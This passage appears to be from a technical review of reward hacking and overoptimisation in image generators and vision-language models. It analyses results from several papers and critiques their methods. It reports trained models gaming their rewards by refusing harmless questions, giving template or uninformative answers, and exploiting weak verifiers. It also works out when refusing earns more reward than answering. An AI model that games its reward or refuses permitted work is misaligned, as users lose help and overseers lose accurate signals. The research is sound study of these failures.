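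| Reward | Method | Task score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | Text 0.58, composition 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text | No penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text | Fixed penalty | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text | GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| Composition | No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Composition | Fixed penalty | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
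| Composition | GARDO, no diversity rule | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Composition | GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned about as fast as training without a penalty and did much less damage. It still lowered HPSv3 from 9.70 to 9.27 in the composition run, whereas the fixed penalty raised it to 10.17. GARDO also preserved Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, but the table omits them because the method uses them to choose which pictures to penalise. The gain in diversity needs the same caution, since DINOv3 was used both to adjust the training scores and to measure diversity.

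Dropping the division by the standard deviation helped a little by itself. In the text run without a penalty, it raised PickScore from 21.82 to 22.05 and lowered text accuracy by only 0.01. This fits the concern that the division magnifies meaningless differences between nearly equal rewards.

The results suggest more strongly that a fixed penalty slows improvement than that it permanently prevents it. Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 on composition with a stronger penalty (β at 0.04) and more training. The counting test by He and colleagues gives their objection some support. They trained on groups of one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the starting model drew correctly 1% of the time. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 9% with β at 0.04, 27% with β at 0.01, 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO. The strong penalty limited accuracy on ten objects, but the weak one barely affected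 it, even though it lowered accuracy on the trained numbers from 77% to 56%.

A moving reference can let the model decline slowly, because each move accepts whatever drift has already occurred, and the reference moves about 20 times or more in a run of 2,000 steps. Only the selection rule guards against this decline, and it relies on two imperfect metrics. When the researchers extended the text run from 600 to 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, diversity from 21.60 to 21.03 and the composition score from 0.65 to 0.60. These losses are small, and a longer run would show whether they continue.

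He and colleagues repeated the composition experiment with DiffusionNFT, an algorithm that trains the generator without calculating probabilities. With a fixed penalty, the composition score rose from 0.72 after 400 steps to 0.90 after 1,200, while HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and Aesthetic Score from 4.87 to 4.55. The penalty slowed the decline but did not stop it, much as the text-only result would suggest. But the unpenalised model had a composition score of 0.94 and an HPSv3 of only 5.66, and the 0.04 difference in composition score seems too small to explain such a large gap in HPSv3.

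Diversity fared worse in these runs, falling from 21.84 to 11.78 without a penalty, to 13.87 after 400 steps with one, and to 14.57 with GARDO. Even the best method lost a third of the original diversity, so the protection Liu and colleagues saw in their pictures may not carry over to other algorithms. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that an adaptive KL penalty reduced blank white backgrounds in DiffusionNFT's pictures while keeping rewards high.

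### One reward or four

Developers can also protect the qualities that a reward omits by rewarding them directly. In *Flow-DPPO*, Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared training on the GenEval2 score alone with training that added CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2, with equal weights. GenEval2 is a harder successor to GenEval.

The paper's main proposal concerns a different distance, between the current model and the version that produced the latest batch of pictures. Flow-GRPO limits this distance by ignoring updates once the probability of a step has changed too much. In an image generator, that change depends heavily on the random noise in the step. At a KL divergence of 0.5, the log of the probability ratio has a standard deviation of 1, while a typical limit allows only about 0.2 in either direction. Flow-DPPO instead calculates the divergence exactly, and blocks an update only if the divergence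 is already over a threshold and the update would move the model further away.

In the table, GRPO-Guard is an earlier correction to Flow-GRPO's limit, and FLUX.2 is a generator with 9 billion parameters. The PickScore and HPSv2 scores are for images generated from prompts outside the training set.

| Generator | Method | Rewards | GenEval2 | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Before training | | 12.4 | 19.99 | 0.210 |
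| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flow-GRPO | One | 56.6 | 19.33 | 0.206 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flow-GRPO | Four | 39.9 | 22.07 | 0.349 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flow-DPPO | One | 78.9 | 20.45 | 0.253 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flow-DPPO | Four | 48.1 | 22.58 | 0.360 |
| FLUX.2 | Before training | | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0.230 |
| FLUX.2 | GRPO-Guard | One | 82.8 | 18.45 | 0.167 |
| FLUX.2 | GRPO-Guard | Four | 49.0 | 21.99 | 0.349 |
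| FLUX.2 | Flow-DPPO | One | 85.1 | 21.27 | 0.285 |
| FLUX.2 | Flow-DPPO | Four | 57.7 | 22.90 | 0.368 |

Adding the preference rewards lowered the final GenEval2 score by 17 to 34 points in these pairs of runs. PickScore and HPSv2 rose well above their starting values, but both were part of the training reward in the four-reward runs. The evaluation used new prompts but the same scores, so the gains don't show that people would like the pictures better. A collapse in diversity could also have gone unnoticed, for the same reason as in the PickScore runs of 2025.

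In the single-reward runs, PickScore and HPSv2 are held-out metrics. By the end of training on GenEval2 alone, Flow-GRPO had lowered both scores slightly on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GRPO-Guard had lowered them severely on FLUX.2, while Flow-DPPO had raised them on both generators. During training, however, the scores rose and then declined with every method, although they declined less with Flow-DPPO. He and colleagues count a reward as hackable only if maximising it can leave the true reward below its starting value. Flow-DPPO's runs look safe by that standard, but a model whose held-out scores have passed their peak is overoptimised even if those scores are still above their starting values.

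The four-reward runs also show that distance from the starting model is a poor measure of damage. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flow-DPPO ended at a KL divergence of 0.0012 from the starting model with one reward and 0.0025 with four. The four-reward model moved about twice as far but had higher preference scores, because its rewards had pushed it toward them.

A penalty on this distance still helped. Ping and colleagues trained FLUX.2 on four rewards and found that a β of 0.001 slowed the early rise in PickScore and HPSv2 but led to a higher final GenEval2 score than no penalty, and the other final rewards were no lower. They attribute this to a better balance between the rewards. Without the penalty, they argue, the model exploited the easy preference scores first and had less incentive to learn composition.

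## A vision-language model that earned reward by refusing

HPS and PickScore are neural networks, and developers usually discover which outputs such a network scores too highly only by training against it. A reward made of written rules is easier to inspect beforehand. Yao, Wang and colleagues trained vision-language models with rule-based rewards in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They published the points for each kind of answer, so readers can calculate when refusing earns more than attempting an answer.

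The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The researchers collected questions from public safety tests, and a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, rated how risky each one was. It also wrote the reference answers: a helpful answer for a harmless question, a short refusal for a risky one, and an answer with a brief safety note for an ambiguous one.

Yao and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on 2,439 reference answers, 88% of them to harmless questions, so that it would answer most questions. They then ran GRPO on 649 questions, 36% of them risky, with a KL penalty (β = 0.04). The main test had 239 harmless questions and 81 risky ones.

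### What a refusal earns

The simplest of the three rewards, the outcome reward, depends on the question's risk label and on whether the response contains a phrase such as "I cannot".

| Question | Points for refusing | Points for any other response |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The reward also deducts 0.01 points per word and 0.3 for heavy repetition, and adds 0.1 to any response longer than five words.

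A model that always recognised harmless questions would lose points by refusing them, but a model that is unsure can score higher by refusing. If a question has a probability p of being risky and is otherwise harmless, a refusal earns 4.5p − 1.5 points on average, and any other response earns 1.5 − 4.5p. Refusing is therefore better once p passes one third. The length deduction lowers this threshold to 23% when the choice is between a 100-word answer and a ten-word refusal, because the answer loses 0.9 points more. Since 36% of the training questions were risky, a model that ignored both the image and the question would earn more by refusing everything than by answering everything.

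A model can also score well with an uninformative answer, because every non-refusal of a harmless question earns the same 1.5 points, whatever it contains. The six-word answer "It is a photo of something" earns 1.54 points in total, while a careful 100-word answer earns 0.60.

The reference reward uses smaller points for refusing or answering and adds a term for matching the reference answer:

3 × √(share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response)

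A response that contains a quarter of the words earns 1.5 points. A refusal of a harmless question and an empty six-word reply both contain few of them. The matching term has nearly all the effect here, because the new points for refusing or answering only move the threshold from 33% to 36% before the length deduction. This reward doesn't use the image. It relies on the reference answer to cover what matters in the picture, much as LLaVA-RLHF's reward model relied on human captions.

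The evidence reward keeps all of this and adds a keyword check. For each training image, Qwen3.5-397B listed the visible objects, people and actions, about 19 items on average. A response earns up to 0.75 points for mentioning items on the list and loses up to 1.6 points for content words that are in neither the list nor the reference answer. A model can earn the bonus by naming a knife, a table and a lamp that have nothing to do with the question. It can also lose points for writing "puppy" when the list has "dog".

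### What the judge counted

The gold reward came from Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest model in the same family. This judge received the image, the question, its risk label and the reference answer, and performed two separate tasks.

In one evaluation, the judge decided whether a single response was reward hacking. Its instructions counted needless refusals, short template refusals, overcautious answers and generic or irrelevant answers as hacking. The hacking rate is the share of the trained model's responses that the judge labelled this way. The rate doesn't measure safety, because the instructions don't list helping with a dangerous request as hacking. They also count a generic answer as hacking even if the reward did nothing to encourage it.

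The judge's other job was to score two answers to the same question from 0 to 10, one from the model after SFT and one from the model after reinforcement learning. The worse rate is the share of questions on which the model scored lower after reinforcement learning. The prompt identified which answer came from that model, which the judge would not know in a more careful comparison.

### Failures where the reward rose

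A hacking rate of 40% doesn't show whether the reward contributed to the failures. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR). NRFR is the share of the trained model's answers that the judge labels as hacking, counting only answers with a higher proxy reward than the SFT model's answer to the same question.

The ten answers below are invented.

| Answer | Proxy reward after training | Judge's verdict before | Judge's verdict after |
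|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher | Good | Hacking |
| 2 and 3 | Higher | Hacking | Hacking |
| 4 | Higher | Hacking | Good |
| 5 | Higher | Good | Good |
| 6 | Same or lower | Hacking | Hacking |
| 7 to 10 | Same or lower | Good | Good |

After training, four of the ten answers are hacking, so the hacking rate is 40%. The proxy reward rose on answers 1 to 5, and three of those are hacking, so the NRFR is 60%. Among the other five answers, the share is 20%. A developer who watched only the reward curve would take the reward gains for progress. Unlike the plain hacking rate, the NRFR shows that most of those gains went to bad answers.

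Yao and colleagues found an NRFR above the hacking rate for the outcome and reference rewards at both 2B and 32B, and took this as confirmation that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The invented answers show why that doesn't follow. Training spoiled answer 1 and repaired answer 4, so the number that were hacking stayed at four. The NRFR doesn't include the judge's verdict on the earlier answer, so it can't distinguish new failures from old ones.

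Cases like answers 2 and 3 could easily occur under the published rules. If the SFT model refuses a harmless question in 30 words and the trained model refuses it in 10, the outcome reward rises by 0.2 points, and the old refusal is counted as a "newly rewarded" failure. Counting only the answers that went from good to hacking would exclude these cases. It still wouldn't show that the reward caused the failures, because a copy of the model trained on a different reward might have failed on the same questions.

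*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the cause, using a similar measure for text-only models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions and rewarded it for meeting a checklist of criteria. A second model, the verifier, decided which criteria each answer met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that three judges from different companies all rejected.

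With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The runs in each subject differed only in the verifier, so comparing them gives much better evidence about cause than a single NRFR does, although the researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind.

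The researchers also tested a warning sign that needs no outside judges. The model writes ten answers to each question with the checklist in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how probable the same answers are without the checklist. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing the checklist. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of when the outside judges' scores peaked, but the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

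### Less hacking, but many worse answers

The table gives the results of Yao and colleagues on clearly harmless or risky questions. The average change is in points on the judge's ten-point scale.

| Model | Hacking, outcome reward | Hacking, reference reward | Hacking, evidence reward | Worse rate, reference reward | Average change, reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% | +0.21 |
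| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% | +0.48 |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% | +0.01 |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% | +0.22 |

Under the outcome reward, the average score fell by 0.98 points for the 2B model and 0.64 for the 32B model, and 54.9% of the 32B model's answers were worse than before. These before-and-after scores are stronger evidence of damage than the NRFR. In the 2B run, the judge's score declined steadily while the proxy reward rose, so stopping early would not have helped.

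The 32B model was hacking on 18.3% of questions but gave worse answers on more than half. A response has to fail clearly to count as hacking, while a worse one may only be slightly less detailed. The outcome reward would produce less detailed answers even without refusals, since it deducts points for every word and gives none for content. Breaking down the scores by length would test this explanation.

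The rate of worse answers also needs a baseline. Suppose two equally good models answer the same questions in different words, and the judge gives them equal scores half the time. Each model will then score worse than the other on about 25% of the questions. The 26.4% under the reference reward at 32B is close to that, and the average score went up, so it is weak evidence that training harmed a quarter of the answers. The 54.9% is too high to explain this way, because two equally good models would each score worse less than half the time.

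The gain from the reference reward may be somewhat smaller than it looks. That reward gives points for using words from a reference answer, and the judge also had that answer. A response could score higher on both just by sounding more like Qwen3.5-397B.

### Whether larger models hack less

In these runs, larger models hacked less, but nearly all of the improvement came by 8B. From 8B to 32B, the hacking rate under the outcome reward fell by only 0.8 percentage points, or two or three answers out of 320. Changing the reward helped at least as much as increasing the size, since the 4B model with the reference reward had a lower hacking rate than the 32B model with the outcome reward.

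Part of the size effect may come from the starting models. The hacking rate includes failures that were there before reinforcement learning, and larger models may have begun with fewer. Models can also refuse harmless questions without reward training. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a safety instruction in the prompt was enough to make Qwen3-VL refuse 43.7% of the harmless questions in one test. Yao and colleagues also trained the 2B model slightly differently, compressing its weights to 4 bits during SFT.

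Other experiments give mixed results on whether larger models hack rewards less. *SpecBench* (2026), a test for coding agents, found less reward hacking in more capable models, but some in every model. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run with 14B and 32B models and the weak verifier, and the share of false credits rose by about 25 percentage points at every size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports training models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a judge that reasons before scoring. The 8B model reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 steps, while the 4B model peaked at around 320.

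A larger model may find the flaws in a reward sooner simply because it learns faster. Yao and colleagues compared all four sizes after five passes through the training questions, so a longer run could change the order.

### Ambiguous questions

The outcome reward gives 2.0 points for refusing an ambiguous question and 0.5 for answering it. The reference answers instead answer the question and add a safety note, an approach that *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of needless refusals, calls a safe completion. The reward therefore conflicts with the judge by design.

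When the researchers added ambiguous questions to both training and testing, the 2B model's hacking rate under the outcome reward rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. They attribute the rise more to the reward than to the questions' difficulty. But the reference reward favours answering ambiguous questions, and the rate rose almost as much under it, from 25.5% to 30.6%. The 4B model's rate rose by 6.1 points under the outcome reward and 3.3 under the reference reward. The outcome reward's bad incentive probably contributes to the rise, but the ambiguous questions also seem to be harder.

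### Charts and a reward for one phrase

Yao and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on questions about charts. When they rewarded only the format of the answer, the proxy reward rose by a factor of 4.7 while accuracy rose by a factor of 1.1. The contrast is real, but the ratio exaggerates it, because it depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding one point to the reward for every answer would turn a rise from 0.2 to 0.94, a factor of 4.7, into a rise from 1.2 to 1.94, a factor of 1.6. The judge's score fell during this run even though accuracy rose slightly, which is more telling than the ratio.

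They also compared three training algorithms on a deliberately absurd reward. One exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and most other responses lost 1, whether or not the question was harmless. GRPO's hacking rate was 48% to 53% across model sizes from 2B to 8B. The rate for RLOO, which compares each output with the average of the others in its group, was 67% to 68%. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B.

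The researchers recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But all three algorithms trained for the same two passes, and at 2B, the size for which the researchers plotted training curves, GRPO was the slowest to raise the proxy reward. It may look safer only because it had learned less of the phrase by the end. Comparing the algorithms at equal proxy reward would show whether GRPO is any safer.

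### Whether a reliable check is enough

The evidence reward's hacking rate was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher than the reference reward's at all four sizes. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the keyword check, which a model can satisfy by naming objects without using them. For charts, they replaced the keyword check with Qwen3-VL-235B, which judged whether the image supported the response's claims, and hacking fell. They conclude that visual evidence helps when the verifier is reliable but does harm otherwise.

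| Visual check | Safety questions, 2B | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Hacking rose from 25.5% to 27.7% | No run |
| Model judge | No run | Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5% |

The two empty cells are the problem. The task changed together with the verifier, so charts might have benefited from a keyword check too, and safety questions might have suffered under the model judge. The formulas differ as well. The keyword version deducts up to 1.6 points for unlisted words, which could have discouraged correct detail, and that deduction may have done more harm than the bonus for naming objects. (A rise of 2.2 points is also only about seven answers, although the same direction at every size makes chance less likely.)

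On charts, the same model served as the verifier in training and the judge afterwards, so any style of answer that misled it would have both raised the reward and lowered the measured hacking rate. Yao and colleagues deliberately avoided this overlap on the safety questions.

A model judge may also be unreliable about images. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked such judges to choose between two answers, then removed the image and asked again. GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it, and no model in the study lost as much as five points on either of two benchmarks. The judges preferred the more informative answer. In one example, the question was about the name of a park, which the photograph didn't show. The judge chose the answer with an invented name, although the same model, when asked directly,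 correctly said that the name wasn't visible. Zou and colleagues did not test Qwen3-VL-235B, but if it has the same bias, it would penalise short answers and refusals too heavily and accept confidently invented answers.

*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests verifier reliability more cleanly, keeping the data and the starting model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) the same while changing how the reward checked final answers. One version asked a language model whether the answer was right, and the other had the same kind of model follow a fixed procedure. On 273 difficult examples, the first version gave the correct verdict 79.1% of the time and the second 91.9%.

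The model trained with the simple question learned to exploit its verifier and scored lower on eight of nine benchmarks, for instance 52.3 against 55.3 on MMMU. Since the benchmarks were not used in training, this is good evidence that a more reliable verifier helps when checking answers. It doesn't show whether the same is true for checking visual evidence.

To check visual evidence, the same researchers had the model describe what it saw, then had a text-only model answer the question from that description. The description earned a reward if the answer was correct. This test of whether a description was sufficient agreed with human judgments 86% of the time. Despite the check's errors, adding the reward raised scores by 2.0 to 3.4 points on three tests of fine visual detail, though it lowered them by 0.3 to 0.7 points on three tests of reasoning.

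Even a reliable verifier is not sufficient, as the text-only experiment shows. Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger verifier agreed with the outside judges on 92% of criteria. On medical questions, those judges preferred the trained model's answers 86% of the time when they followed the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's answers 78% of the time without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. About 90% of the checklist's weight was for including something, and very little was for avoiding errors.

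A perfectly accurate check for objects in a photograph would have the same weakness, because a response could name every object correctly without answering the question. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) proposes choosing the check for each response from a set of specialised models and simple rules, so that the reward covers the location of objects, the reasoning and the answer. This addresses both what the reward measures and how accurately it does so.

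### One family and one task

Yao and colleagues trained only Qwen3-VL models, and the judge was from the same family. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found that Qwen-based judges tended to favour captions by other Qwen-based models in nine of twelve pairings. This bias would largely cancel out here, because the judge compared two versions of the same model.

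Shared mistakes are a greater concern, as they were with LLaVA-RLHF's reward model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training these models partly by distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs. Human ratings of even a few hundred answers would give some idea of how often the judge misses an error.

The rewards were also unusually crude. Few developers would deliberately give points for refusing ambiguous questions, and a reward model fitted to human comparisons would have different and less visible faults. The 42.6% therefore measures the effect of these particular rules on a small model, not how often vision-language models hack their rewards in general.

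Finally, Yao and colleagues measured damage only on the tasks they trained the models on. A model that refuses may still be able to read the picture. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports that visual information remains available inside vision-language models while they decline to answer. Finding out whether the overcautious models lost any general abilities would require testing them on unrelated tasks before and after training.

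## Safety training with little reported loss of ability

Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests can weaken its other abilities, even when every refusal it learns is correct. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in text-only reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their main model, s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen-32B-instruct already trained to reason. They trained it for five passes on one of two datasets, each containing 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. In SafeChain, a long piece of reasoning precedes each refusal. In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, the reasoning is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!"

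| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

AIME24 and MATH500 test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on these tests than it had before it learned to reason. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the model's test scores by 7 points.

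Two other 32B reasoning models each lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal. After training on SafeChain, the one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point. The other, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The study used only supervised fine-tuning, with no reward, so the loss of ability looks like forgetting and can't be reward overoptimisation. The paper cautions that the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

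### Lost or only suppressed

A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, and Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek-based model lost so little because the examples resembled its own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on the smaller s1.1-7B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal lowered its average on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the examples in its own words, the average fell only to 48.7%, and 96.3% of its answers to harmful requests were still safe.

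Rewriting may help partly because it replaces a fixed sentence with varied ones, as well as because the wording is familiar. It recovered 30 points for DirectRefusal and 21 for R1-ACT, another dataset with a set pattern of reasoning, but only 3 for STAR-1, whose reasoning follows the details of each request more closely.

Some of the measured loss in reasoning may also come from refusals. A refused problem counts as wrong even if the model could still solve it. Xie and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models kept repeating the refusal phrases, which they say explains why the models' answers to mathematics problems shared so little wording with the original model's. The original model refused none of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After DirectRefusal it refused half, and just ten training examples produced nearly the same rate.

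### A reward with changing weights

The crudest reward in Yao and colleagues' experiments gave every refusal of a risky question the same score, regardless of how much it helped the user. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, using a learned reward that adjusts the balance between safety and helpfulness for each request.

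They began with the models' perception of risk. In one of their examples, a user asks how to make a left turn and the photograph shows a dangerous drop where the road should be. The original model gives ordinary driving directions. An image encoder trained on captions learns what a picture contains but little about how dangerous it is, so the researchers retrained the encoder to group pictures by labelled severity of risk. For an image i and another image p with the same label, the loss is

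−log( e^(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₖ e^(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) )

where z is the encoder's representation of an image, k runs over all the other images in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates near images from distant ones. The loss falls as images with the same label move closer together than the rest. Ordinary photographs form a class with no risk.

The next step was SFT on 9,772 answers, about a tenth of which describe the potential harm in a picture. The SIUO test pairs pictures and questions that look harmless separately but are dangerous together. On this test, SFT alone raised Qwen's share of safe answers from 38.8% to 40.1%, while SFT after the encoder training raised it to 48.8%. The encoder training alone lowered it to 33.3%, so the language part of the model apparently had to learn to use the new representations.

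To build the reward model, the researchers had six models answer each question. GPT-4o then rated every response five times for helpfulness and harmlessness, on a scale from −2 to 2, and chose a weight for each of the two criteria. For a harmless request, the weights are 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, so a refusal without explanation, which is rated −1 for helpfulness, scores −1 overall.

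For a risky request, with weights of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, the same refusal is rated −1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, so it gets a reward of −0.3. Clear but dangerous instructions, rated 2 and −2, get −0.8. A refusal that explains the danger and suggests a safe alternative might be rated 1 and 2, which gives a reward of 1.7.

The weights then move towards whichever quality the five ratings agree on more. If the harmlessness ratings agree more in this example, the target becomes 0 and 1, and a random step might move the weights halfway there, to 0.15 and 0.85. But all five ratings come from GPT-4o, so agreement indicates consistency but not necessarily accuracy.

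The finished reward model outputs three scores (helpfulness, harmlessness and a weighted total), and only the total serves as the reward. It doesn't output the weights, and the network has to infer from the picture and the request how much safety should count.

### What the theorem covers

Wen and colleagues describe their reward model as theoretically guaranteed. It learns the helpfulness, harmlessness and total scores together. According to their theorem, it should predict the true scores more accurately than a model trained on the total alone or one that learns the separate scores first and the total afterwards. This is because the helpfulness and harmlessness labels carry extra information about the same network weights.

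The theorem concerns errors in predicting scores. It doesn't cover how training on those scores affects a vision-language model, so it doesn't guarantee safety or preserved ability. The proof also has a gap, because it gives the joint model a smaller upper bound on errors in predicted preferences, which doesn't establish that the errors themselves are smaller.

The measured accuracies are better evidence, though GPT-4o also supplied the labels for them. On pairs of responses whose labelled scores differed by at least 2, the joint model chose the better one 96.3% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the two-stage model and 79.1% for the single-score model.

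The researchers used GRPO for the reinforcement-learning stage, with 20,000 prompts, 32 responses per prompt and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01). A fifth of the prompts tested general abilities. In a comparison run with the single-score reward, Qwen learned to give template refusals even to legitimate questions.

### Six tests of general ability

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before and after | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before and after |
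|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, MM-SafetyBench | 48.8, 31.7 | 56.5, 31.7 |
| Safe answers, SIUO | 38.8, 63.5 | 14.4, 55.4 |
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 67.8, 67.2 | 24.3, 25.4 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 88.5, 89.1 | 66.0, 68.8 |
| GQA (objects and relations) | 60.7, 61.4 | 59.7, 60.7 |
| TextVQA (text in pictures) | 83.8, 83.8 | 76.6, 76.4 |
| VizWiz (blind people's photographs) | 72.5, 78.9 | 68.9, 67.8 |
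| VQAv2 (everyday photographs) | 83.6, 84.2 | 76.5, 75.0 |

Both models became much safer. GPT-4o also judged Qwen more helpful than before in 62.7% of decided comparisons on BeaverTails-V and 87.2% on SPA-VL. These two figures should be read with some caution, because the training prompts drew on the same two sources and GPT-4o had labelled the training data.

Qwen's general abilities look intact, since its only drop was 0.6 points on MathVista. LLaVA's average over the six tests rose from 62.0 to 62.3, but three of its scores fell, including VQAv2 by 1.5 points. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety tax as the fall in a model's average score on reasoning tasks, or zero if the average doesn't fall. Applied to these six tests, that definition would give LLaVA a tax of zero.

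An average can hide far more than this. Wen and colleagues also trained Qwen with DPO on their dataset. Five of the six scores rose slightly, while MathVista fell from 67.8 to 52.4. The average dropped by just 2.1 points, and without the mathematics test there would have been no sign of a tax at all. (Part of the fall could come from a change in how the model formats its answers, which the paper doesn't examine.)

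The tests also overlap with the training. Nearly 53,000 items in the dataset came from general sources, including VQAv2, ScienceQA and MathV360K, a collection of mathematical questions about pictures. The results therefore show that a model can keep abilities it is still trained on, but they are weaker evidence about abilities absent from the dataset, such as writing code from a screenshot.

### Safety examples with full reasoning

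Xia, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MSR-Align*, also reported that safety training preserved general ability, but they used imitation. In each of their examples, the reasoning identifies what is in the picture, cites a written safety rule and justifies the decision before the answer begins. A vision-language model wrote the reasoning, and GPT-4o discarded any example without full marks. (The paper gives the size of the dataset as 1,000 examples in one place and 11,930 in another.)

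They fine-tuned three small vision-language models on this dataset and, for comparison, on two earlier safety datasets. The three middle columns give the percentage of safe answers on each safety test, and MM-Vet measures general ability.

| Model | Training data | BeaverTails-V | MM-SafetyBench | SPA-VL | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-R1 (3B) | None added | | | | 38.6 |
| VLM-R1 (3B) | SPA-VL | 67.2 | 67.7 | 57.5 | 35.8 |
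| VLM-R1 (3B) | BeaverTails-V | 75.0 | 67.2 | 61.9 | 28.0 |
| VLM-R1 (3B) | MSR-Align | 98.9 | 95.8 | 94.3 | 36.1 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | None added | | | | 32.1 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | SPA-VL | 63.8 | 59.1 | 61.3 | 19.5 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | BeaverTails-V | 70.2 | 69.7 | 55.0 | 27.4 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | MSR-Align | 97.1 | 97.0 | 93.1 | 30.0 |
| R1-VL (2B) | None added | | | | 29.3 |
| R1-VL (2B) | SPA-VL | 55.4 | 63.4 | 58.7 | 28.1 |
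| R1-VL (2B) | BeaverTails-V | 65.1 | 72.5 | 62.5 | 28.0 |
| R1-VL (2B) | MSR-Align | 96.8 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 28.9 |

Training on MSR-Align produced much safer models than training on either comparison dataset, and the models kept more of their general ability. But all three models scored lower on MM-Vet than they did before training, which doesn't fit the claim that MSR-Align preserves or improves reasoning. (VLM-R1's score of 28.0 after training on BeaverTails-V is probably a copying error, because every component score in that row matches R1-VL's.)

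InternVL's scores fell on all six component skills. R1-VL's overall score fell only slightly because it gained 7.4 points in spatial awareness while losing points on other skills, including 3.5 in mathematics. MM-Vet has only about 200 questions, so any one of the three overall drops could be due to chance, though it is less likely that all three are. The paper also lists a different test, MME-CoT, for step-by-step reasoning in its description of the experiments, but the results are for MM-Vet.

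VLM-R1 lost about 6% of its original score, while SafeChain cost s1.1-32B about 11%. Those results are closer than the papers' conclusions suggest.

### Counting refusals of harmless requests

Huang and colleagues and Xia and colleagues measured safety only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The ability tests partly check for excessive refusal, because a refused question counts as wrong. But they are unlikely to reveal a model that refuses only borderline requests, such as a question about sharpening the kitchen knife in a photograph.

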